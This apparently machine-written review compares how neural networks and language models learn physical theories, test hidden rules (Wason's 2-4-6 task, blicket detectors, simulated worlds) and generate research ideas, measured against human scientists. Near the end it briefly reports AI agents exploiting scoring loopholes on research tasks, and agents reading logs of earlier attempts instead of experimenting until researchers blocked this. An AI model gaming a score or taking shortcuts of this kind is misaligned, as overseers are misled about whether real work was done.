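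Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With these inputs, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away, because each predicted position became an input for the next. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. The models then predicted orbits well, but they still didn't have an accurate internal representation of force.

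The number of past positions available to the model, called the context length, made the difference. Newton's theory needs only two. The last two positions show how the planet is moving, and gravity determines how that motion changes. If the time between positions is a short interval Δt, and the units make the sun's gravitational strength equal to 1, then approximately

next = 2 × current − previous − (Δt)² × current / r³.

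A planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, with Δt = 0.2. If it is at (1, 0) now and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier, the formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.040, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A Keplerian calculation would instead fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue along the curve.

Liu and colleagues measured how accurately they could read the quantities of each theory from the models' internal activity. The figures are the share of variation explained, at the best layer:

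| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A small change in design thus moved the same kind of network from one human theory towards the other. The Keplerian models also predicted more accurately. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two, so training only for accurate prediction does little to push a model with a long context towards Newton's theory.

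It is doubtful that the short-context model discovered Newton's law, because the researchers chose a context of two knowing that Newtonian mechanics needs exactly that much. Liu and colleagues reply that locality, the assumption that the future depends on the present state and not on a long history, is very general and far weaker than building in the law. It is certainly weaker than what Lemos and colleagues assumed. As Vafa's team notes, they had already recovered the law of gravitation with a network designed around Newton's laws of motion. But someone studying an unknown phenomenon would not know in advance which context length was right. Liu and colleagues also speculate that a Newtonian model would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

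### Whether the probe damages the model

A second reply is that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, because it alters the model's weights. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear readout that left the model unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the readout's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model's estimates.

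They found a likely cause in the fine-tuning data, which they reconstructed from Vafa's study. Every star in it had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses. Fine-tuning on it weakened the model's internal information about speed and distance but left its information about mass intact. Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. In a simulation of an exploding star, a network that predicted the explosion badly showed little sign of representing the explosion's energy, with a correlation of 0.21. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, because the network had learned about the energy during the test itself.

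These results seriously weaken the claim that the orbit model contained nothing like Newton's force, but they don't establish that it had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation, which is no more than Liu and colleagues found for force in the models they call Keplerian, though the comparison is rough because the experiments differ. The best formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contained the correct 1/r² term plus a leftover expression made of sines, and they describe it as an approximation.

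Vafa and colleagues had also anticipated this kind of reply. Many quantities may be readable from a network's activity, and a readout can't show which of them the network uses. Internò's method detects information about force, while Vafa's probe tests whether the model uses such information when it learns something new, as people expect a theory to be used. A stronger test would change the internal value for force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity representing one number in a sum.

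### Whether separately trained networks find the same theory

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on the same physical systems and compared the theories the networks learned. Their "AI scientists" are copies of one small network that start from different random weights. They are not language models and don't choose experiments.

The networks could form either of two standard theories of mechanics, each of which derives an object's motion from a single function. In Hamiltonian mechanics the function is kinetic energy plus potential energy, and in Lagrangian mechanics it is kinetic energy minus potential energy. For a weight on a spring with position x and velocity y, in units where the mass and spring constant are both 1, the kinetic energy is y²/2, the potential energy is x²/2 and the true acceleration is −x.

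- The Hamiltonian is H = y²/2 + x²/2, and its rule gives the acceleration as −∂H/∂x = −x.
- The Lagrangian is L = y²/2 − x²/2, and its rule, which is simpler here than in general, gives (∂L/∂x) / (∂²L/∂y²) = −x/1 = −x.

Each network learned a separate function for every physical system. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicted the acceleration by combining 172 candidate expressions built mostly from the function's derivatives. A network could therefore learn either theory or one of many mixtures.

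Fu, Liu and Tegmark first trained networks on the spring, then added a harder system every 10,000 steps: a pendulum, a body under gravity, a spring obeying Einstein's relativity, and two invented systems. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts. With only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned something like a Hamiltonian. From the gravity problem onward, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian.

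The theories also became simpler as more systems were added. In one network that the researchers followed closely, the number of terms that mattered for the spring fell from 20 to 6. Some networks failed when a new system was added, which suggests that their earlier theory had fitted only the earlier data. A few failed on an easy system but succeeded after harder ones were added. When the difficult systems came first, the networks came to rely on somewhat different terms.

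The paper answers the question in its title with a qualified yes, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. When 50 networks were each trained on the same single system, the main pattern of activity in their final layers was strongly correlated from one network to another. But for the simpler systems, that pattern mostly matches the true acceleration, which all the networks were trained to output, so the correlation is closer to agreement on results than on theory.

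The shift to the Lagrangian is more informative, but the set-up favoured it. The networks received positions and velocities, which the Lagrangian rule can use directly. The Hamiltonian rule needs momentum, which in the harder systems is not simply proportional to velocity. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result "not extremely surprising" and suggest letting future networks choose their own coordinates. In a double pendulum, where one pendulum hangs from another, the Lagrangian accounted for 97% of the measured variation and the Hamiltonian for 73%. For the relativistic spring, both accounted for more than 99.9%.

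Physicists regard Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics as equivalent. Whether a Hamiltonian network and a Lagrangian network count as different therefore depends on how detailed the description is, as with the clock and pizza methods of addition.

### The case for convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim about agreement, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the hypothesis is that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

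A representation here is the list of numbers a network computes internally for an input. Two networks' lists may have different lengths, and their entries have no common meaning, so researchers compare how the same set of inputs relate to each other within each network. One approach is to find each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and count how many are shared. Another is to measure how similar the whole arrangement of inputs is, commonly with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1.

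The evidence most relevant to science comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), which compared models trained on molecules, materials and proteins. The models took different kinds of input and had different training tasks, but their representations were significantly aligned, and the better models had more similar representations. The paper suggests that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

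### The critics

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) re-tested the hypothesis and found that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being meaningfully more alike, and that combining scores across many layers also inflates them. The paper's correction shuffles the inputs, so that one network's representation of a dog might be paired with the other's representation of a teapot. Any similarity that remains after shuffling must come from something other than shared content.

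After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in shared neighbours remained. Larger networks were more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. This narrower claim is called the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can itself remove the trend in CKA when researchers apply it to the best score across layers. They conclude that it is still an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

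*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the similarity between language models was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the computation that produces the answer. The models, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks had an average similarity of 0.864 on the CKA measure, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a good deal of the likeness came from the shared design. CKA's reliability is disputed, so these two numbers need caution, but they show why a high score alone is not evidence of a shared understanding of the world.

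Another objection is that models can perform similarly even when their internal representations are disorganized. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, in which information that belongs together is split into separate, redundant pieces and mixed with pieces of unrelated abilities. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that, as a consequence for science, two networks can match on ordinary data but predict different results from an intervention. For example, two models might predict every observed orbit equally well but disagree about how the orbits would change if the star's mass doubled.

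Even researchers sympathetic to the idea that models converge disagree about what they converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on its target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and that a better test would examine how a model uses its representations in a task. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that capable models often come to treat the same things as similar. It is much less clear that they reason about those things in the same way.

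### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with people

Whether models agree with each other is separate from whether they agree with human theory. The clock-arithmetic networks seem to agree with each other but not with people. Fu's networks formed recognisably human theories, but not all the same one. The transformers in Liu's study matched Kepler or Newton depending on a single setting.

Agreement between models is also limited evidence that they are right. Networks with similar designs and overlapping training data can make the same mistakes, just as two laboratories using the same faulty instrument can get the same wrong result. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the models had little in common, which is why the comparison of molecule, material and protein models is interesting.

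Tests of agreement with human theory can also miss a sound theory that no physicist has proposed. Vafa's probe needs a candidate world model to test against, and Liu's readouts work only for quantities someone has thought to look for, so a network that had learned such a theory could fail both tests and look like a collection of heuristics.

These comparisons all concern the theory a network ends up with. Kepler and Newton reached their theories by proposing ideas and checking them against observations, whereas these networks received ready-made data and training adjusted their weights. Even a network that internally computed orbits using Newton's laws would have arrived at that method differently than Newton did.

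## Finding a hidden rule by experiment: models and people compared

Psychologists have long studied scientific reasoning by giving people a hidden rule to find and letting them run their own tests. Researchers can give language models the same task and compare how models and people search, including which tests they choose and what they do with a favoured guess when a result contradicts it.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

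In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it. They proposed their own triples, and an experimenter said whether each one fitted. They could announce a rule at any point and carry on if it was wrong.

Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "rises by two" and tests 8-10-12, 1-3-5 and 20-22-24. The answer is yes every time, so the player announces the guess, but the actual rule is "any rising numbers". More tests of the same kind would never have exposed the mistake, because every triple that rises by two fits both rules. The player needed to test a rising triple that doesn't rise by two, such as 1-2-3. The answer would have been yes, which would have shown that the guess was wrong.

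*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results. Six of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement, and 21 found it in the end. For every test that fitted their current guess, the six made 1.79 that did not, while the others made 0.24. Psychologists call the preference for tests that fit one's guess confirmation bias, and traditionally regarded it as irrational.

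In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that this judgment was too simple. Trying cases that fit a guess, which they called positive testing, can also refute it. Whether it does depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, as Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, explain. Three cases can arise from 2-4-6:

| Player's guess | True rule | Tests that can refute the guess |
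|---|---|---|
| Rises by two | Any rising numbers | Only those that break the guess: 1-2-3 gets a yes |
| Any rising numbers | Rises by two | Only those that fit the guess: 1-2-3 gets a no |
| Rises by two | Three even numbers | Both kinds: 1-3-5 gets a no, 2-8-4 gets a yes |

Wason's example led players into the first case, but a scientist doesn't know in advance which case applies. Positive testing is often a sensible way to start. Someone who suspects that a certain mould kills bacteria will learn more from dishes that contain the mould than from dishes without it, where usually nothing happens. But scientists also make guesses that are too narrow. Bertolazzi and colleagues give the example of Newtonian mechanics, which turned out to be a special case of relativity.

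### How language models play

*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment from December 2024, gave 11 language models a harder version of the game. For each of ten rules, a model saw three lists of whole numbers that fit the rule and could then test five lists at a time for up to 19 rounds. For one rule, the examples were 3-3-6-9-9-18, 7-7-14-21 and 4-4-8, where each number either repeats the one before it or is the sum of the previous two.

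The models solved 11% of the rules on average. Claude 3.6 Sonnet did best with four out of ten, OpenAI's o1-preview solved three, and four models solved none. According to *Numberwang*, about a quarter of the attempts failed because of incorrectly formatted answers, which is unrelated to scientific reasoning. The next most common failure was confirmation bias, even though the prompt told models to avoid it. Some models also added special cases to a refuted guess instead of abandoning it. The researchers played four rounds among themselves and found the rule in 2 to 11 turns, but their rules were mostly simpler, so these rounds are a poor human baseline.

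Jhaveri and colleagues stayed closer to Wason's design. They tested eleven model versions on 80 games each, with up to 45 tests per game. Success ranged from 6% for the smallest model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every version made more tests that fitted its guessed rule than tests that violated it. Switching on written reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41% but strengthened this bias. The model then made 0.14 violating tests for every fitting one, down from 0.50.

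Two remedies that psychologists had developed for people also helped some models. In one, the player has to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its opposite. In the other, the player has to propose a new triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. The remedies raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six model versions that reasoned in writing. The other five versions gained little, and on average did worse when they had to find two rules.

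Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models on transcripts produced with the second remedy. The trained models also improved at a game about causes, without any reminder. The smaller model solved 60% of a set of competition mathematics problems within six attempts, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Confirmation bias in these models therefore looks more like something training can change than a fixed feature of how they reason.

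Newer models less often choose tests that fit their current guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers in the original task with words, because models have almost certainly read about that task. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and have to work out that the rule is "animals", although "vertebrates" also fits. The examples always came from a narrower category than the rule, so players tended to start with a guess that was too narrow. GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% of the rules, the highest share of the 12 models, and only 27% of its tests fitted its current guess. Among models without extended written reasoning, between 66% and 82% of each model's tests fitted its current guess, and the best of these models found 41% of the rules.

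GPT-5.2-Chat thus tests in roughly the opposite way from most of Wason's participants. In 92% of the games it lost, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". Lost games ran for the full 20 turns, which left more time for strange guesses, so these may be a result of being stuck rather than the cause of failure. No people played this version, so it is unknown how often they would propose spelling rules.

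Other games measure when a player commits to an answer. In *Can LLMs play the game of science*, Louapre (2026) had 12 models play Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which players deduce a secret rule about which cards are allowed. Louapre rated the models' boldness, which a success rate alone would not show, on a scale from overcautious to reckless.

### The blicket detector

Developmental psychologists use a machine called a blicket detector to study how people learn about causes. Some objects, the "blickets", can switch the machine on, and the rest do nothing. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough. Under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on the machine together.

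*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a text game. An agent had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets, and up to 32 steps to put objects on the machine or take them off. It then had to identify the blickets, which usually required working out the rule too.

The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, consistently did worse under the AND rule, especially with eight objects. A comparison program that always took the most informative action solved every game, and needed about the same number of steps for both kinds. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that AND rules are not inherently harder and that the models have a "disjunctive bias", a preference for explanations in which any one cause is enough.

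The comparison program shows that an ideal player would have no trouble with AND rules, but an ordinary player might. With four objects, there are 15 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, or 30 possibilities in all. Suppose two objects are blickets and a player tests all four one at a time. On an OR machine, the light comes on twice, and the player then knows both the blickets and the rule. On an AND machine, the light stays off and 11 possibilities remain. A player who starts with a pair of objects does better, because either result rules out 15 of the 30 possibilities. Part of the models' difficulty could therefore come from starting with the simplest tests, as many people would.

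Some models were evidently bad at interpreting evidence as well as at collecting it. GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models a complete record of the ideal program's tests, which left only one possible answer. All the models improved on AND machines, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on AND machines than on OR machines.

To compare the models with people, GX-Chen and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the player only watches. The player first sees a machine that clearly follows an AND rule. The player then sees three new objects, A, B and C. Neither A nor B switches the machine on alone, but A and C together do. Nobody tries C alone. If the machine still follows an AND rule, A must be a blicket, but if it follows an OR rule, only C is.

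Four-year-olds usually applied what they had just seen and called A a blicket. Adults tended not to, and most models answered like the adults. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports that the pattern also held for low-income families in Peru. The study explains that children and adults both start by thinking the AND rule less likely, but children revise that view more readily when the evidence contradicts it.

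The models were also less like children in how they explored. They tried fewer combinations on OR machines than on AND machines, whereas children in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) averaged about 12.4 actions on each type. Each group had only about 20 children, who varied widely, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

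GX-Chen and colleagues then tried to correct this with a scaffold that asks the model for many different hypotheses, discards duplicates, and treats the rest as equally likely. The model repeatedly chooses actions that should rule out as many hypotheses as possible and updates the list after each result. With enough hypotheses on the list, agents did as well on AND machines as on OR machines, even with eight objects. Evidently the models could handle AND rules but hadn't given them enough weight. People may have a similar problem, since half of the adults who had to list their ideas before experimenting with the BigTrak toy tank included the right rule.

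### Adults who run their own tests

Most of the evidence that adults struggle with AND rules came from experiments in which they watched someone else's tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults choose their own, with four objects and two blickets, and gave six language models the same game. The table shows how often players identified both the blickets and the rule:

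| Player | OR machine | AND machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 46% | 4% |

Adults did fairly well on AND machines, but they needed an average of 9.6 tests there, compared with 6.4 on OR machines. GPT-5 outscored the average adult on both. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally scored below the "top human" players, but no model could have beaten that group because they defined it as people with perfect scores. The model results are less certain than they look, because each model's 24 games per rule were six arrangements played four times each.

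Another group of adults watched a replay of someone else's tests. They saw the same evidence but identified the AND blickets only 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed their own tests but then saw the results of someone else's, and they scored only 12%. People seem to learn best when they see the results of tests they have just chosen themselves.

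Models and people also made different mistakes. When a model misidentified the blickets, it usually got just one object wrong. Such near misses were less common among people.

### Equations and invented laws

Rules about triples and blickets are very simple. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models with 174 hidden equations of three to five variables, such as A + B/C. An agent set the variables, saw the output, and tried to work out the equation. Inquiry learning is a teaching method in which students find things out through their own investigations. The models, of which GPT-4o is probably the best known, were already old when the study appeared.

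Without guidance or worked examples, GPT-4o solved 16% of the equations and the other models solved fewer. In the games the researchers examined closely, only 22% of the agents' experiments changed one variable at a time, the standard way to isolate a cause. The agents also tended to commit to an early hypothesis and adjust it rather than replace it, and they often noticed that an output rose without working out by how much. Knežević and colleagues point out that students have all these difficulties too, but they base the comparison on earlier research about students. No people attempted these equations.

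Guidance modelled on classroom teaching raised the share of experiments that changed only one variable to 92%. Llama-70B's success rate rose from 13% to 25%, and Qwen-32B's from 6% to 20%. The guided agents also received feedback on whether their hypotheses were correct, but that feedback alone had helped these two models only slightly. With guidance, both models experimented much as a textbook recommends but still failed on at least three-quarters of the equations, so poor choice of experiments was not their main problem.

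A model tested on a familiar equation or law may remember the answer instead of discovering it. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tried to rule this out at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, and gave each about five laws that don't hold on Earth. They keep the laws secret so that future models can't learn them in training.

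The agent, Albert, had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours in each world. Its scaffold divided the work into four roles, all played by the same language model. An "Explorer" made the first observations. A "Theorist" then proposed several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a "Director" chose one, and a "Technician" carried it out. The last three repeated this cycle until the Director submitted a theory.

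With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemical laws and all but one of the causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two chemical laws. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics. These are the best of three runs. Rowstron and Chadha didn't deduct points for false laws, so a theory that included them could get the same score as one that didn't.

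Albert's results are strong evidence that language models can do more than recall laws they have read about. They are much weaker evidence that models choose a human-like method, because the scaffold imposed one by making the model propose rival hypotheses and test them. In early runs, some agents with access to old logs tried to read earlier attempts instead of experimenting, and Rowstron and Chadha had to block this.

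A second ARIA task left the method more open, and the models approached it in different ways. They had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, and they lost points for each experiment after the first 15. When the models could write their own programs, GPT-5.4 typically made small changes to a promising mixture and used about 35 experiments. Gemini 3.1 often ran large automated searches and used about 159. Gemini found better materials on average but lost many more points for extra experiments.

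Albert's worlds are also tidier than real laboratories, because everything that matters in them is observable. *CausalGame* tested 29 agents on problems with noisy measurements, biased samples and hidden factors that influence both a supposed cause and its effect, and the agents consistently failed.

### What shared errors prove

In these games, both models and people have favoured tests that fit their guess, neglected rules that require several conditions at once, and stuck with early hypotheses. Agents doing laboratory work also often ignore evidence. Models and people may share these mistakes because they search in the same way. Alternatively, models may have copied them from human writing, or the task may cause them in any learner that can't consider every possibility.

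The difficulty of the tasks explains much of the poor performance. Wason's example suggests a rule that is too narrow, and testing objects one at a time reveals little about an AND machine, whether a person or a model does the testing. But difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-4o still did worse on AND machines when it had all the evidence it needed.

GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models copied this bias from people, because adults wrote most of the training text and the models' answers resembled those of adults. But if models generally absorbed human biases, they should show many others. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 11 judgments about an effect with two possible causes. For instance, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain a less likely explanation for wet grass, but people typically lower their estimate of rain too little.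 Most models didn't share this bias and followed the rules of probability more closely than people did. Copying may still explain particular biases, but models don't copy human biases as a general rule.

The idea that models and people share a method has the least support, because they look less alike in the details. Models' wrong answers tend to be off by one object, and some models propose rules about spelling. GPT-5.2-Chat mostly tries to disprove its guesses. The same remedies help people and models, but this is weak evidence of a shared method, since advice to look for counterexamples should help any player who neglects them.

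An experiment could separate these explanations by training several copies of one network from scratch. One copy would learn from ordinary human text and another from text rewritten so that AND and OR causes are equally common. A third would learn without human text, only from rewards for solving other hidden-rule games in which both rules are equally common. All three would then play the blicket game. Every copy should do worse on AND machines if the difficulty lies in the task, but only the first should if the bias comes from human text. Retraining an existing model would not distinguish the explanations, because practice could remove the bias whatever its source.

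To test whether models and people share a method, researchers would also need to compare the order of tests and the wrong guesses game by game, and change something that affects people for a known reason. Samiei's replay condition would suit this well, because adults did worse when they watched tests that someone else had chosen, even though the evidence was the same. Researchers could give a model a record of its own tests in one game and an equally informative record of another player's tests in the next. If the model did worse with the other player's record, as people did, that would be better evidence of a shared method than another shared wrong answer.

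## Research ideas from models and from scientists

In the hidden-rule games, someone else had chosen the question. Scientists also have to decide which ideas are worth testing. Several studies from 2026 compare the ideas models propose with those in papers written by humans.

### How the largest comparison worked

The largest comparison comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's hypotheses, its background facts and the puzzle it addressed. A filter discarded any background or puzzle that was too close to the paper's hypotheses.

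Next, 26 language models received the background and the puzzle, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had proposed. Seven were reasoning models, and the other nineteen answered without writing out any reasoning. They included GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 but no Anthropic models, and all are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Bao and colleagues then emailed authors five of the models' ideas about their own paper, picking ideas that differed as much as possible. Authors who passed a short test on the rating terms scored each idea from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how likely they were to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

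The scientists were most willing to pursue ideas they thought were likely to be true. Each extra point they gave an idea for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.12 for novelty and 0.13 for feasibility. They also favoured ideas that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the models' ideas, even after the analysis accounted for how highly they rated those ideas.

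These ratings can't show whether models have better or worse ideas than people, because the scientists knew the ideas came from AI and rated no human ideas alongside them. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared AI ideas with human ones in a study with more than 100 language-processing researchers. The human ideas averaged about 4.5 for novelty and the AI ideas about 0.6 points higher, with no clear difference in feasibility. But we can learn little from novelty scores about how a model arrived at its ideas, and the kinds of ideas that models propose or leave out are more informative.

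### Predicting that nothing will happen

A null hypothesis states that there is no effect, difference or relationship. Statisticians pair one with almost every prediction as a formality, so Bao and colleagues tried to count only "substantive" nulls, which the researcher expects to be true.

One example concerns how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. The human authors predicted that changing the mix would make no difference, because hostility between parties rests on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce hostility. The reasoning model o3 predicted that this would reduce hostility among weak partisans but increase hostility among strong ones.

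People rarely propose substantive nulls, but models do so much less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the number with at least one was:

| Source | Type | Papers with a null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | – | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Direct | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 2 |
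| o3 | Reasoning | 2 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 1 |

Models and people also disagreed about when a null was appropriate. Across the full set of papers, in 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, none of the models did.

Bao and colleagues tested whether models proposed fewer null hypotheses than scientists because they had too little information. The gap remained when models read the paper's introduction instead of a summary, and even a system that could search the web rarely proposed a null. The gap also remained for journal articles from 2026, which the models are very unlikely to have seen in training. About 1% of the human hypotheses in those articles were nulls, compared with at most 0.35% for any model.

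### How widely the ideas range

Bao and colleagues measured diversity with an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Among hypotheses about the same paper, those from the direct-answering models were the most alike. Hypotheses were about as similar between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

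They also treated each hypothesis as a step away from its puzzle and measured how much a model's steps varied across many papers. A model that takes the same kind of step from every puzzle gets a low score. On one version of this measure, the reasoning models scored 0.15 and the direct-answering models 0.09. The reasoning models did not differ significantly from the human authors, which is impressive because the human group pools thousands of people.

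Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, since model size alone doesn't explain it. That is plausible, but reasoning models are also trained differently, and the study didn't test the same model with and without reasoning.

Two groups can have equally varied ideas that still differ from each other. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorted 11,683 human ideas and matching ideas from newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, into categories. One of its measures is the share of ideas that would have to change category for the two sets to have the same distribution. For example, if 60% of human ideas and 80% of a model's ideas proposed a new technique, and the rest proposed a new dataset, that share would be 20%. All nine model settings were far from the human distribution.

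### Methods for testing an idea

Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, studied how models propose to investigate a question. They gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 the research question from each of 1,000 recent computer-science papers and asked for a method. They compared the models' methods with an inventory of the experiments in those papers, breaking both into parts such as the AI systems used, the type of dataset and the measure of success.

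The models' ideas differed most from the papers in whose AI systems the experiments used. This difference was about three to five times as large as any other, on a standard measure of how far two distributions diverge. The models rarely suggested the obscure academic systems that appeared only once in the inventory, and the share of such systems was 23 to 24 percentage points lower in their ideas than in the papers.

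The models' choices were also much narrower. Carlon and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of AI systems, which counts common choices more heavily than rare ones. Ten systems used equally often have an effective number of ten, but if one accounts for nearly all the uses, the number is close to one. The effective number was 1,232 for the papers and between 59 and 96 for the models.

Part of that gap comes from comparing one model with a thousand research teams. A single computer scientist answering all 1,000 questions would probably also rely on familiar tools. The papers also record what researchers ended up using, perhaps after months of work, while the models gave only their first suggestions.

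The similarity between models is harder to dismiss. When Carlon and colleagues ranked the options by how often each source chose them, the models' rankings generally correlated more strongly with each other (0.55 to 0.68) than with the papers' rankings (0.33 to 0.56). This is compatible with the wide range of hypotheses that Bao's team found in reasoning models, because a model can propose varied ideas and still choose the same few tools to test them.

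### Agents that carry out their own studies

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found little originality in agents' solutions to AI research tasks, although agents can develop an idea over days or weeks, which might make their work more original. It examined 252 solutions, the best of three attempts by each model at each task. Most combined established techniques, and only three (1.2%) counted as novel after human review. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a sound new approach. However, the tasks rewarded a high score, and human engineers also mostly combine known techniques when that is the goal.

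*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail a much larger experiment that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged messages. The human operators supplied topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most of their experiments were on small language models.

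Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar preprints by humans, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's, but according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results.

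The small difference in novelty is weak evidence. Bao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate human and AI hypotheses, and it gave the AI ones an average of 6.67 for novelty and the human ones 4.36. When it had to choose the more novel of two AI ideas, it agreed only 53% of the time with the scientist who had rated them. If the judges of the agents' studies also favored AI work, the scores understate how far ahead human work was.

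Ahmad's team found a far larger gap in continual learning, which means teaching a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. But major conferences, whose reviewers look for novelty, had accepted all the human papers, while the agent studies had not been selected this way. The fairest estimate of the gap probably lies between the two comparisons.

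The agents readily reported negative results, which earned them the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis. But Maier reports that, of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the failure to find an effect as proof that there was none. Human scientists make the same mistake about as often. Bao and colleagues cite a study of three leading psychology journals in which authors drew that conclusion from 72% of the non-significant findings in their abstracts.

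### Why models rarely propose null hypotheses

Models might propose so few null hypotheses because they think differently from scientists, but the scientists also had different information. Authors often know their results, or at least preliminary ones, before they write down a hypothesis, so some of their null hypotheses may describe what they had already found. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this. To remove the advantage, they would have to give the same background and puzzle to scientists who had never seen the results.

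The instructions may also have discouraged nulls, because they called for "publishable, novel" hypotheses and journals are reluctant to publish null results. A scientist with the same instructions might avoid nulls too. The checks with longer introductions and newer articles changed what the models read, so they don't address this problem.

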